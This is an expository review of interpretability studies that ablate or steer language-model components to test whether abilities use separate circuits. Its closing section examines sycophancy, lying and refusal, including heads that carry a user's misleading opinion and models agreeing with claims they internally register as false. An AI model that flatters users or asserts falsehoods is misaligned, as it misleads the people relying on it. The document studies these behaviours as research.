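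To recognise the symptoms, they trained a classifier on transcripts from patients and healthy speakers. They added 259 examples of machine gibberish so that the search would not mistake a broken model for an aphasic one. The search had three steps:

1. Zero each head alone, and rank the heads by how probable the classifier then considers the target type of aphasia.
2. Disable heads together in that order until the probability exceeds 0.5.
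3. Restore any heads whose return leaves the probability above 0.5.

The search produced aphasia-like speech in 54 of 66 combinations of model, story and target, and mostly gibberish in the rest. With 101 heads disabled, Llama-2-13B-chat generated "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me" for the story of Cinderella, which the classifier labelled Broca's aphasia.

Across 13 pairs, the Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and story shared 517 heads, against 165 expected by chance. The median pair shared 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion, and the overlap was significant in 11 of the 13 pairs. Some of the shared heads were in both lesions only because of how the search broke ties. Without those heads, the total was 383, against 156 expected by chance, and the overlap was significant in nine pairs.

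The ranking step helps explain how different symptoms can come from shared heads. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. Both searches therefore began with similar heads. Removing the shared heads may disrupt language in general, while a smaller number of other heads may determine which disorder the result resembles. This is a different reason to conclude that one system can produce crossed deficits.

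The overlap is weaker evidence about aphasia in particular. Both searches tend to select heads whose loss changes the model's output in any way, so lesions chosen for any two language failures might share more heads than random sets do. The researchers could test this by searching for a lesion that causes an unrelated failure, such as writing in the wrong language, and measuring its overlap with the aphasia lesions. The search also returns only one lesion for each target, and other lesions with fewer heads in common might produce the same two symptoms.

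The classifier would make the symptoms look doubly dissociated in any case. It divides a total probability of 1 among five classes, so an answer that scores above 0.5 for Broca's aphasia must score below 0.5 for Wernicke's. Every successful pair of lesions will therefore show a crossed pattern on the answers used to guide the search. Accuracies on two sets of questions don't have this constraint, so both can fall at once.

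On new prompts, which are a fairer test, the Broca and Wernicke lesions almost never produced their target type of aphasia. It appeared in only 1 of 184 scored answers to the other story and five further prompts. The lesions still did broad damage. Across all 54 successful lesions, including those that targeted aphasia of any type, the median score on 15 short tests of comprehension and repetition fell from 8.5 to 4. The median log-probability of the right answer on exam questions fell by 0.89, which means the probability fell by a factor of about 2.4. These results do not support calling either set of heads a circuit for a particular language ability.

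### Testing the method on a known answer

Two circuits can also look different when they do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models one copying task, such as continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D", and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They searched for a circuit three times in each model for each of four token-frequency bands and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits.

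The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But the connections found for one frequency band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band gave different circuits that worked equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference "phantom specialization". A researcher who relied only on overlap would have reported separate circuits for copying rare and common tokens.

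This study used another unit, the connection between two parts. Many researchers find a circuit of connections but then test it by keeping every outgoing connection of the parts involved. Doing so raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points, because it kept far more of the model than the search had selected. In ablation, zeroing a whole part because one of its connections belongs to a circuit, as Feldhus and colleagues did with the evaluator, removes more than the circuit and may make the circuit look less specific than it is.

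The finding of no specialisation would mean little if the method could not detect separate mechanisms where they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a positive control, a case where they knew the answer in advance. They trained small transformers to follow two rules. Under one cue, the model had to find the queried token earlier in the prompt and copy the token after it. Under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and output the queried token's partner from a memorised list. For example, if the query was "K", the prompt contained "K" followed by "7", and the list paired "K" with "3", the right answer was "7" under the first cue and "3" under the second.

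The rules correspond to in-context retrieval and parametric recall, the two abilities most often confounded in ablation experiments. A model trained on two rules may still use the same parts for both, so before searching for circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues confirmed by direct ablation that six trained models relied on different groups of parts for the two rules. They then applied the same search and transfer tests as in the copying study. The circuits for the two rules differed in structure and function, so the method did detect the separation. But these tests keep a circuit and disable everything else, so they don't show how much accuracy should remain when an experimenter ablates the circuit instead.

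Mondorf and colleagues calibrated their search on networks they had compiled directly from short programs, so they knew which neurons carried out each operation. The search recovered all of those neurons. Compiled networks are an easy test because training did not spread the computation across redundant parts. The trained two-route networks are more realistic, but they are still small and have only two rules.

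A positive control tests whether a method can find a separation that exists. To measure how often the method reports a separation that doesn't exist, an experimenter would also need networks in which one mechanism serves both behaviour classes. She could run the full ablation experiment on both kinds of network with each unit she plans to use. If ablating whole blocks failed to separate two routes known to be distinct, its failure to separate two behaviours in a large model would be weak evidence that the model isn't modular.

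## Tests of separate circuits for language, recall and reasoning

A model can use different circuits for narrow tasks, such as copying a word and completing a sum, without separating broader abilities. Researchers have also tested whether language, factual recall and reasoning use separate circuits. The largest of these tests is in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, which Pengrui Han and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in August 2026.

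### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The human brain has largely distinct networks for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and reasoning about other people. Han and colleagues tested whether language models have similarly separate circuits. They used 8 language tasks, such as choosing the verb that agrees with a subject, and 20 formal tasks in arithmetic, logic and code. They also used 9 physical tasks, such as deciding whether an object floats, and 9 social tasks, such as inferring how someone feels. They assigned each task to the brain network they expected it to engage, although neuroscientists have not tested many of these tasks directly.

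The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters and came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. For each task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching to score every neuron in the MLP blocks, pairing each prompt with another that has a different correct answer, such as "86 + 15 =" with "86 + 16 =". The top 0.1 per cent of neurons formed the task's circuit, which had 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. A task counted only if the model answered both prompts correctly in at least 60 per cent of pairs, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

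Circuits for two tasks in the same domain had an average Jaccard index of 12.9 per cent, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by circuit overlap alone nearly reproduced the four domains. Its grouping scored 0.78 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance.

Han and colleagues then ablated each task's circuit and measured accuracy on every other task. They left out the diagonal of the effect matrix, because ablating a circuit is almost certain to harm the task that guided the search. A within-domain drop is therefore the damage that one task's circuit does to a different task in the same domain. It averaged 25.9 percentage points, against 2.5 points across domains:

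| Domain | Drop within the domain | Drop its circuits cause in other domains | Drop other domains' circuits cause in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Each domain passes the row and column comparisons on average, so each doubly dissociates from the other three taken together. The social domain has the weakest results, and neither of its comparisons is statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146). The overall pattern appeared in all six models, with within-domain drops of 18.2 to 26.4 points and cross-domain drops of 2.1 to 3.8 points.

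The headline figure of 25.9 mostly describes formal reasoning. The twenty formal tasks form 380 of the 580 ordered within-domain pairs, so they have about two-thirds of the weight in the average. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the figure to 19.1. Eight of the formal tasks are also very similar, asking for sums or products of two or three numbers, written in digits or in words (with subtraction and division mixed in). If ablating an addition circuit damaged logic or code, that would be better evidence of a shared system for formal reasoning than damage to another kind of addition.

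The averages could also hide entanglement between specific domains. Circuits from the 37 tasks outside the social domain lowered social accuracy by 3.7 points on average. If the nine physical circuits accounted for half of the total drop, they would lower social accuracy by an average of about 7.6 points, almost as much as the social circuits do. An effect matrix with a separate cell for every pair of domains would show whether any two are entangled in this way.

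### What replacement tests on an unrelated task

Han and colleagues took the replacement activations from the task they were testing. For example, to test the subject–verb circuit on addition, they ran "86 + 15 =" and replaced the activations of the circuit's neurons with those from "86 + 16 =".

Like any swap between paired prompts, this replacement doesn't change a neuron that is equally active on both, even if the model depends on it. Suppose a neuron signals that the prompt is a sum, and the model can't add without that signal. The neuron has the same activation for both sums, so the replacement doesn't change it and the model can still add. Zeroing the neuron would stop the model from adding.

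A small cross-domain drop shows that the subject–verb neurons carry little of the information that distinguishes 101 from 102, but not that the model can add without them.

The search has the same limitation, because attribution patching also relies on the difference between the two activations. Both the search and the ablation could therefore miss a neuron that all four domains need. The search also scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt, so it could miss neurons that matter only at earlier tokens.

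Within a domain, replacement can exaggerate how much the model needs the neurons, because it also supplies evidence for the wrong answer. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with mean and zero ablation. Each cell gives the drop within the domain, followed by the drop that the domain's circuits cause elsewhere:

| Domain | Alternative input | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
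|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6; 0.4 | 6.2; 0.6 | 8.5; 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9; 2.7 | 8.0; 0.6 | 6.2; 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9; 3.6 | 1.8; 0.6 | 3.7; 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6; 1.5 | 1.9; 0.6 | 1.5; 0.6 |

The three methods agree on the direction of every comparison but not on its size. Zeroing a physical circuit lowers scores on other physical tasks by only 3.7 points, and zeroing a social circuit lowers scores on other social tasks by 1.5 points. The model can therefore perform these tasks almost as well without these neurons, perhaps because others compensate or because many more neurons contribute. Because zeroing removes constant signals, the small cross-domain drops in the last column are better evidence of sparing than the replacement results, but they cover only neurons that the search selected.

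Larger circuits were less selective. When Han and colleagues replaced the top 5 per cent of neurons in the same model, the average drop was 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 across domains, a ratio of 2.6, compared with 9 at 0.1 per cent.

They used zeroing at 5 per cent for an example they call a double dissociation. They asked the model how a rubber band left in a hot car differs from one kept at room temperature. With language neurons zeroed, the model got the physics right but made errors such as "entangment". With physical neurons zeroed, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions. The example illustrates the pattern, but it covers only one question in one model.

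### Whether shared vocabulary explains the domains

Physical tasks mention objects and materials, while social tasks mention people and feelings. Their circuits might therefore group by subject matter, regardless of the reasoning the tasks require.

Han and colleagues ran the same search on GPT-2 Small, which can't do most of the tasks. It answered both versions correctly on 77 per cent of the language pairs, but on only 3 per cent of the formal pairs, 5 per cent of the physical pairs and 9 per cent of the social pairs. The last three scores are below chance because the model usually preferred the same answer for both versions. Circuits within a domain still overlapped 2.67 times as much as circuits across domains, but this was mostly due to the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.57 (p = 0.05). Han and colleagues conclude that the finer division appears only in models that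 can solve the tasks.

GPT-2 Small is a weak control for this purpose. The top 0.1 per cent of its MLP neurons is only about 37 neurons, so its overlap estimates are coarse. It probably also represents word meanings less richly than a model hundreds of times larger. A large model that understood the vocabulary but reasoned badly would be a better comparison.

As a more direct check, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead of by neuron overlap. Grouping by sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a whole sentence, scored 0.39 on the index where neuron overlap scored 0.78. Averaged word vectors scored 0.36, word counts 0.12, and the input embeddings of Qwen2.5-32B 0.04. The team then tested whether two tasks in the same domain share more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicts. The excess was 0.38 to 0.47 standard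 deviations when they controlled for one of the three word-based measures, but only 0.14 when they controlled for sentence embeddings. Similarity of meaning may therefore explain a good part of the grouping, but not all of it.

Prompt format may also be a cause. Seven of the nine physical tasks use one template, in which the model sees two labelled examples and then labels a third case. Three of the nine social tasks also use two labelled examples. If ablating the physical circuits harmed those three tasks more than the other six, format would be part of the explanation.

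None of the 46 tasks tests open recall, so the effect matrix has no column that would reveal entanglement with stored facts. To decide whether a rubber duck floats, a model may need to do little more than recall that rubber ducks float. The physical-reasoning circuits may therefore supply knowledge about objects rather than reason about them.

### Formal and functional language tasks

A smaller study, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025), reached a more mixed conclusion about language. It compared formal competence, which is getting the form of language right, with functional competence, which is using language to reason, track a situation or state facts. Neuroscientists have found that a single brain network responds to both grammar and word meaning but not to reasoning. If language models had a similar network,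 circuits for formal tasks would overlap heavily with one another and very little with circuits for functional tasks.

The experiments used five models with two to eight billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned. The formal tasks were subject–verb agreement, pronoun gender, the use of words such as "ever", plurals of invented nouns, and naming a category ("Roses are a type of"). The functional tasks were indirect object identification, greater-than comparison, recalling capitals, tracking which box holds an object, and reporting an object's colour. Each circuit was the smallest set of top-scoring connections between model parts that kept at least 85 per cent of the model's performance when every other connection carried activations from an altered prompt.

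The median Jaccard index was 0.15 between two formal circuits and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. Formal circuits therefore had little in common with functional circuits, and only slightly more with one another. The clearest groups covered a narrower range of tasks. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country scored 0.43, and the circuits for the three tasks that require keeping track of people or objects averaged 0.27.

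Hanna and colleagues considered whether functional circuits contain formal ones, since the model has to read the question in either case. They added symbolic arithmetic and repeating a random token, two tasks with almost no language. The circuits for these tasks overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average, much like the other functional circuits, so reading English sentences doesn't explain the overlap. Every circuit also included every MLP block. Leaving out the connections common to all tasks cut the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

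#### Running one circuit on another task

They also measured how well one task's circuit performs another task. Let $m$ be the intact model's score on the second task, $m_\varnothing$ its score when every activation comes from the altered prompt, and $m_C$ its score when only circuit $C$ keeps its original activations. Cross-task faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing},$$

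so 0 means that the circuit contributes nothing and 1 means that it performs the task as well as the whole model.

The median was 0.11 when a formal circuit ran another formal task and 0.14 when a functional circuit ran another functional task. When a circuit of one type ran a task of the other type, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. When tasks were grouped by which circuits perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group, separate from the functional tasks. This division was clearer when the units were whole heads and MLP blocks or single neurons.

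The groups are distinct, but a typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task. In the version published in 2026, Hanna and colleagues suggest that formal tasks draw on a common pool of mechanisms and that several circuits from the pool may be able to solve the same task. They also acknowledge that treating category naming as a formal task is disputable, since knowing that a rose is a flower could count as knowledge of the world. When the circuits were grouped by overlap, the category-naming circuit fell among those for the functional tasks that track people and objects.

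Hanna and colleagues kept each circuit and disabled the rest of the model, so they did not test whether the model can still handle grammar when a recall circuit is disabled.

#### The objection to earlier "language networks"

Hanna and colleagues chose this design partly because they distrust zero ablation. Other researchers had zeroed a set of parameters, found that performance fell in many languages, and reported a "core linguistic region". They had not checked whether the damage was specific to language, so the region might support the model's abilities in general.

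A second group had selected the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. Zeroing those neurons harmed the model, and the group concluded that it had found a language network. Hanna and colleagues point out that a few outlier neurons in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A search for large differences will tend to select these neurons. Even storing their values imprecisely can ruin a model's performance, so zeroing them would cause severe damage whether or not they had anything to do with language.

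Random neurons are a poor control for this problem because few of them are outliers. An experimenter could instead match the random neurons to the selected ones by activation size, or test whether the model can still do arithmetic after the same ablation. The objection applies less to the 46-task study, which chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer and found that zeroing them did little harm in other domains.

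### Recall and reasoning in one model

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report a double dissociation between recalling facts and reasoning. They gave a model 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, and looked for layers, attention heads and neurons whose activity differed between the two. They then zeroed or replaced the activations of the parts that seemed specialised. The drops in performance, in per cent, were:

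| | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts disabled | 15 | 2 |
| Reasoning parts disabled | 3 | 14 |
| Random parts disabled | 2 | 2 |

Subtracting the random drops leaves 13 and 0 in the first row and 1 and 12 in the second. This is the pattern a double dissociation requires, with almost no entanglement.

The paper's text gives the change in reasoning after the loss of the recall parts as 3 per cent, but its table gives 2. That discrepancy is trivial. A more serious problem is that drops of 2 or 3 percentage points can't come from a single pass through the test, because with 30 questions of each kind, one question accounts for 3.3 points. The small drops might be averages over several ablations, but Fartale and colleagues don't explain how they calculated them. The two large drops amount to four or five questions each.

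The abstract also describes a consistent pattern in the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral families, but Fartale and colleagues ran their experiments only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They list Llama and Mistral among their plans for future work.

#### Fifteen layers against three

According to Fartale and colleagues, early and middle layers mainly support recall, while deeper layers support reasoning. Their list of consistently specialised layers doesn't fit this account. It assigns 15 of the model's 28 layers to recall, ranging from layer 3 to layer 25, and only layers 1, 2 and 18 to reasoning. Two of the three reasoning layers therefore come before all the recall layers.

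The unequal numbers also make the ablations hard to compare. If Fartale and colleagues disabled whole layers, the recall lesion was five times as large as the reasoning lesion, and no single random control could match both. But they probably disabled much less, because their random control lowered performance by only 2 per cent. When Feldhus and colleagues zeroed one random head and nine random MLP blocks in Qwen2.5-7B, open recall nearly vanished, so disabling 15 whole layers should have severely impaired the model. Readers can't judge whether the control was a fair match without knowing how many parts of each type Fartale and colleagues disabled.

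Their method is also open to Hanna and colleagues' objection about outliers, because it selects parts by differences in activity rather than by effects on the answer.

#### Whether the reasoning questions need recall

One recall question is "What is the capital of France?" The matching reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The prompt contains the answer, so the model doesn't need to recall anything. It could answer by copying the only continent in the prompt, or by recalling that Paris is in Europe without using the premises.

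The other reasoning questions come from linguistics competitions. In one, the prompt contains a few sentences in Chickasaw, a Native American language, with English translations, and the model has to translate new sentences into Chickasaw. This requires inferring rules, but also finding the right words in the prompt.

The reasoning questions include the information needed to answer them, but the recall questions do not. A crossed pattern could therefore reflect the difference between in-context retrieval and parametric recall, even if the model has no separate circuit for reasoning.

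Two more classes of behaviour would help to distinguish these explanations. In the first, the model would report a fact stated in the prompt, without inference. If disabling the reasoning parts also harmed performance on this task, those parts would be doing at least some retrieval. In the second, the model would reason from facts that the prompt omits, as in "On which continent is the capital of France?" Disabling a genuine recall circuit should harm performance on these questions even if the model could still reason.

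### Following instructions and learning from examples

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) used a different intervention in *Causal Head Gating* and found a separation between two ways of telling a model what to do. They multiplied each attention head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and trained the gates to improve the model's predictions on a task while leaving the model's weights unchanged.

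They trained the gates twice from the same starting point, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once with slight pressure towards 0. If a gate stays high both times, its head helps with the task. If it stays low both times, the head interferes. If it follows the pressure, the head is irrelevant. As predicted, disabling heads in order of their scores for each role lowered performance for helpful heads, raised it for interfering heads and hardly changed it for irrelevant heads.

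#### Many sets of heads for one task

Nam and colleagues repeated this ten times with different random seeds for each of three tasks, in four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters. The heads that mattered changed from run to run:

| Task | Heads that helped in every run | Heads that helped in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
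| Mathematics | 18–38% | 74–81% |

They describe this as low modularity, because a head's role depends on which other heads are active. The result concerns how a model performs one task and doesn't show that two tasks share the same heads, but it suggests that many different sets of heads are sufficient for syntax or common sense. Disabling one set might leave another working, and this redundancy could prevent a double dissociation from appearing. Mathematics had a much larger stable core, so a fixed ablation is more likely to disrupt it.

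#### Separating the two formats

To compare two abilities, Nam and colleagues trained one set of gates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to preserve performance on one kind of prompt while destroying it on another. They used six simple tasks, such as producing antonyms or naming capitals. One kind of prompt gave ten worked examples, and the model had to infer the task from them. The other gave an instruction and a single example. They trained the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth.

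Comparing the two formats is a strong control for recall, because both require the same knowledge. Gates trained to disable learning from examples reduced accuracy on capitals to zero when the prompt gave examples, but the model could still name the capitals when given an instruction, so the gates can't have removed the facts. Testing on a task left out of training is just as important, because the training objective almost guarantees a crossed pattern on the other five tasks.

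The separation was incomplete, however. These are the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, when the held-out task was turning singular nouns into plurals:

| Ability the gates were trained to destroy | Drop with examples | Drop with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples | 98 | 77 |
| Following instructions | 6 | 98 |

Every row and column comparison is in the direction a double dissociation predicts, but a cross-effect of 77 points is too large to count the other ability as spared. Nam and colleagues judge that performance with an instruction survived the loss of learning from examples in three of the six tasks, and that performance with examples survived the loss of instruction-following in four. Both results held in only two tasks, translating English into French and changing verbs to the past tense. The evidence for a double dissociation is therefore good in those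 two tasks and partial in the others.

The two formats also differ in length, so gates that destroy learning from ten examples might be disrupting the handling of longer prompts. The experimenters could test this by adding irrelevant text to the instruction prompts. Random gates of the same strength would show how much of the 77-point drop comes from generic damage.

### Which disagreements remain

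The four studies measured different things, which accounts for part of their disagreement:

| Study | Unit | How the experimenters chose the parts | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | MLP neurons | Estimated effect on the answer | The circuit |
| Hanna and colleagues | Connections, whole parts and neurons | Smallest set that keeps 85% of performance | Everything outside the circuit |
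| Fartale and colleagues | Layers, heads and neurons | Differences in activity | The selected parts |
| Nam and colleagues | Attention heads | Trained gates | The output of gated heads |

Circuit size may explain much of the apparent conflict over overlap. When Han and colleagues enlarged their circuits from 0.1 to 5 per cent of neurons, overlap across domains rose from 3.0 to 10.2 per cent, while overlap within domains rose only from 12.9 to 14.1 per cent. The figures for the larger circuits are close to the medians reported by Hanna and colleagues, which were 11 per cent between formal and functional tasks and 15 per cent among formal tasks. The units differ and the match may be a coincidence, but the larger circuits alone would have been weaker evidence that the model is modular.

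Circuit size doesn't explain the results for neurons. Hanna and colleagues found little overlap even between formal tasks, although their neuron circuits covered much more than 0.1 per cent of the model. The two studies also define "neuron" differently. Han and colleagues scored the hidden neurons inside MLP blocks, while Hanna and colleagues scored single dimensions of the output that a head or block adds to the residual stream. The choice of unit can determine whether circuits look specific, so settling whether grammar has a common set of neurons would require a comparison that uses the same unit in the same models.

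Three of the eight language tasks in the 46-task study test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these", and a fourth tests whether a verb agrees with its subject. Because these tasks are so similar, they raise the average overlap within language. Both studies include tasks on subject–verb agreement, pronoun gender, words such as "ever", invented nouns and category names, so a reanalysis restricted to these five would remove the difference in task choice.

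The low modularity that Nam and colleagues describe is compatible with the other findings, because even if many sets of heads can do the same job, the sets for grammar could still differ from those for arithmetic. Redundancy would also help explain why zeroing the most important physical neurons in Qwen2.5-32B reduced performance so little.

The separation of recall from reasoning is the least settled. The 46-task study has no recall class, and the reasoning questions of Fartale and colleagues can be answered from the prompt. The most suggestive evidence is a minor result from Hanna and colleagues, who grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them. The two tasks on countries and capitals formed a cluster separate from both grammar and the other functional tasks. But the two tasks use the same facts, so the cluster may be specific to geography. To test this, researchers would need to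 find circuits for other kinds of facts, ablate each one, and then give the model reasoning questions whose facts appear in the prompt.

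## Sycophancy, lying and refusal as behaviour classes

Recall and arithmetic are skills, so tests of them have right answers, and damaging the model usually lowers its score. Sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), lying and refusal are dispositions. For example, a model that agrees with a false claim could often have corrected it. Tests of these dispositions measure how often the model behaves a certain way, and damage can raise or lower that rate.

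A lower sycophancy rate after an ablation is ambiguous. Suppose a user endorses a wrong answer to a four-option question and the model adopts it every time. An ablation that reduces the model to guessing cuts its sycophancy rate from 100 to 25 per cent, because it now picks the user's option only by chance. Its accuracy despite the misleading opinion rises from 0 to 25 per cent. Both changes look like improvements. The damage is visible only in the model's accuracy on the same questions asked without an opinion, which also falls to 25 per cent.

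The same thing can happen with lying. A model that can correctly answer a set of true/false questions gets all of them wrong when it follows an instruction to lie. If an ablation destroys the knowledge it needs to answer them, it gets half of them right by chance and seems to lie half as often. An ablation can also eliminate refusals by leaving the model able to produce only gibberish.

If the scoring looks for phrases such as "you're right" or "I can't", a change in the model's wording can be mistaken for a change in its behaviour. Experimenters who report a rate of sycophancy, lying or refusal therefore also need to measure accuracy on the same items without the pressure to agree or the instruction to lie, and the share of outputs that count as answers.

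### Agreement with true statements

A model can also become less sycophantic by disagreeing with everything. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested for this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct using steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it writes. The vector was the average difference between the model's activations when it disagreed with a user and when it agreed.

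He presented 25 topics from two opposite sides and counted a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60 per cent of the time. It did so on seven topics, including whether cats or dogs are better. Testing only one side is not enough, because agreement can also reflect a stable preference. For example, the model agreed 90 per cent of the time that books are better than movies, but it usually rejected the reverse.

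Steering cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 88.9 per cent, from a baseline of 93.2. It also cut agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14.3 per cent, from a baseline of 95.7. (Elsewhere he gives the second reduction as 20 per cent.) Agreement with the opposite falsehoods started below 6 per cent, so it could barely fall. An experimenter who tested only opinions and falsehoods would have missed the drop in agreement with facts.

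### Heads that carry the user's opinion

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, tracked accuracy on the plain question, accuracy after a misleading opinion, and the sycophancy rate. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it on four-option science questions. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user endorsed a wrong option. For Llama, these were about a third of the questions it had answered correctly on its own.

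If ablating a head reduces sycophancy, the head might carry the user's opinion or it might help to select an answer. To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues added a version of the prompt with no opinion, in which the right option and a wrong one swapped letters. The model's answer changes from, say, D to B in both altered versions, but only one contains an opinion. They then copied activations at the last token from the run on the original prompt into each altered run. In Llama, this began to restore the original letter at layer 17 in the swapped version, but at about layer 12 in the opinion version. The opinion therefore reaches the last position several layers before the model selects an answer.

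Individual attention heads showed the same division. Heads after layer 16 had similar effects in both versions (r = 0.85). Some earlier heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. Replacing the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads with their outputs from the plain run cut Llama's sycophancy rate from 100 to 13.5 per cent.

Zeroing one opinion head raised Llama's accuracy under the misleading opinion by up to 44 points and lowered plain accuracy by at most 6 points. In Mistral and Gemma, the largest gains were 16 and 17.8 points, and plain accuracy fell by at most 4.9 and 5.3 points. The gains were smaller because more heads share the signal in those models. Zeroing a small group of heads at once in Llama removed most of the sycophancy and lowered plain accuracy only slightly.

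A gain of 44 points is more than guessing could produce, and the high plain accuracy shows that the model could still answer correctly. The size of the effect is less certain. Selection put both plain accuracy and sycophancy at 100 per cent, so any disturbance could only lower them, and some of the sycophantic answers may have been easy to change. Chen and colleagues report no control that ablates random heads, which would have measured this. They also ranked heads for ablation by the sum of their two accuracies, which favours heads whose removal does little harm to plain accuracy.

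This is a single dissociation. Ablating the late heads would be a poor test for the opposite dissociation, since the model needs them to output the user's answer as well as its own. A better second lesion would remove the facts, which should lower plain accuracy and leave agreement with the user intact or even increase it.

#### Two kinds of pressure

Mostly the same heads carried the opinion when the model answered freely instead of choosing an option, when the user objected in a second turn, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. In each case, eight of the ten strongest early heads in Llama were the same as before.

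Only four of the ten heads were the same when the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer. Several of the heads specific to this format encode the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress it. If so, yielding to an opinion and yielding to doubt may be separate behaviour classes. The two groups of heads are good candidates for a double dissociation, but Chen and colleagues compared them only by patching. They did not ablate each group and test the model under both kinds of pressure.

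### A shared circuit for sycophancy and lying

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that sycophancy and lying use the same circuit. In this account, certain attention heads detect that a statement is false, whether the model judges it in isolation or a user asserts it, and a sycophantic model agrees with the user despite that signal.

He ranked heads by how much their average output differed between two kinds of prompt. For sycophancy, the user proposed a right or wrong answer and asked whether it was correct. For what he calls factual lying, the prompt asked whether a statement was true or false. "Lying" here refers to an internal signal that distinguishes false statements from true ones, and the model need not lie in the task. In a separate test, he instructed seven models to lie.

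Pandey found that in 12 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40 to 87 per cent of the top attention heads for sycophancy were also top heads for factual lying (a Jaccard index of 0.25 to 0.76). Only about one shared head would be expected by chance. Pandey also measured the causal effects of 275 connections in Gemma-2-2B on both tasks, and the effects on one task correlated almost perfectly with those on the other (r = 0.993).

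#### Accuracy after the ablation

Zeroing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent but barely changed accuracy on factual statements, which went from 69 to 70 per cent. A loss of knowledge therefore doesn't explain the extra agreement, at least as measured by a true/false test. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference, not knowledge.

This result also weakens the claim of a shared circuit. Pandey chose the heads partly because they respond to whether a statement is true, yet the model judges truth equally well without them. Other heads may compensate when the model judges an isolated statement, or the shared heads may respond to falsehood without being needed to detect it. Either way, the result is a single dissociation between sycophancy and factual judgment.

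The accuracy control is much weaker in Qwen3-8B, which scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing, both before and after the ablation. The control is more informative in Qwen2.5-32B, where accuracy fell only from 68.5 to 67.5 per cent. The effect on sycophancy in Qwen3-8B was the reverse of Gemma's. The intact model agreed with every wrong opinion, and zeroing the shared heads lowered that rate by 61 points. If the heads help a model to resist pressure, removing them should not make it agree less.

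Pandey also zeroed other heads with equally large output weights. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the shared heads moved the margin between agreeing and disagreeing by 3.91 logits, while zeroing these matched heads moved it by 0.61. The difference was much smaller in Mistral-7B, where the shifts were 0.45 and 0.31 logits.

The measured overlap depends on how the heads are ranked. In Llama-3.1-8B, Pandey found that the two tasks shared 21 of their top 32 heads when ranked by differences in output, but only 3 of their top 15 when ranked by activation patching. Three is still more than expected by chance (p = 0.001), but an overlap that small does not suggest that the two tasks use the same circuit in that model.

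#### Two contrasts

Chen and colleagues dispute Pandey's interpretation of the attention heads he identified. Both of his sycophancy prompts contain an opinion, one right and one wrong, so the prompts differ in whether the opinion is true. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that these heads reflect truthfulness. They instead compare a prompt that contains an opinion with one that doesn't, and find heads that carry the opinion.

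The two accounts are compatible. One group of heads could carry the answer the user prefers, while another encodes that this answer is wrong. Ablating the first group should lower sycophancy, as it did in Llama, and ablating the second should raise it, as it did in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating each group in the same model would show whether they are separate, but Chen and colleagues did not ablate the heads Pandey studied.

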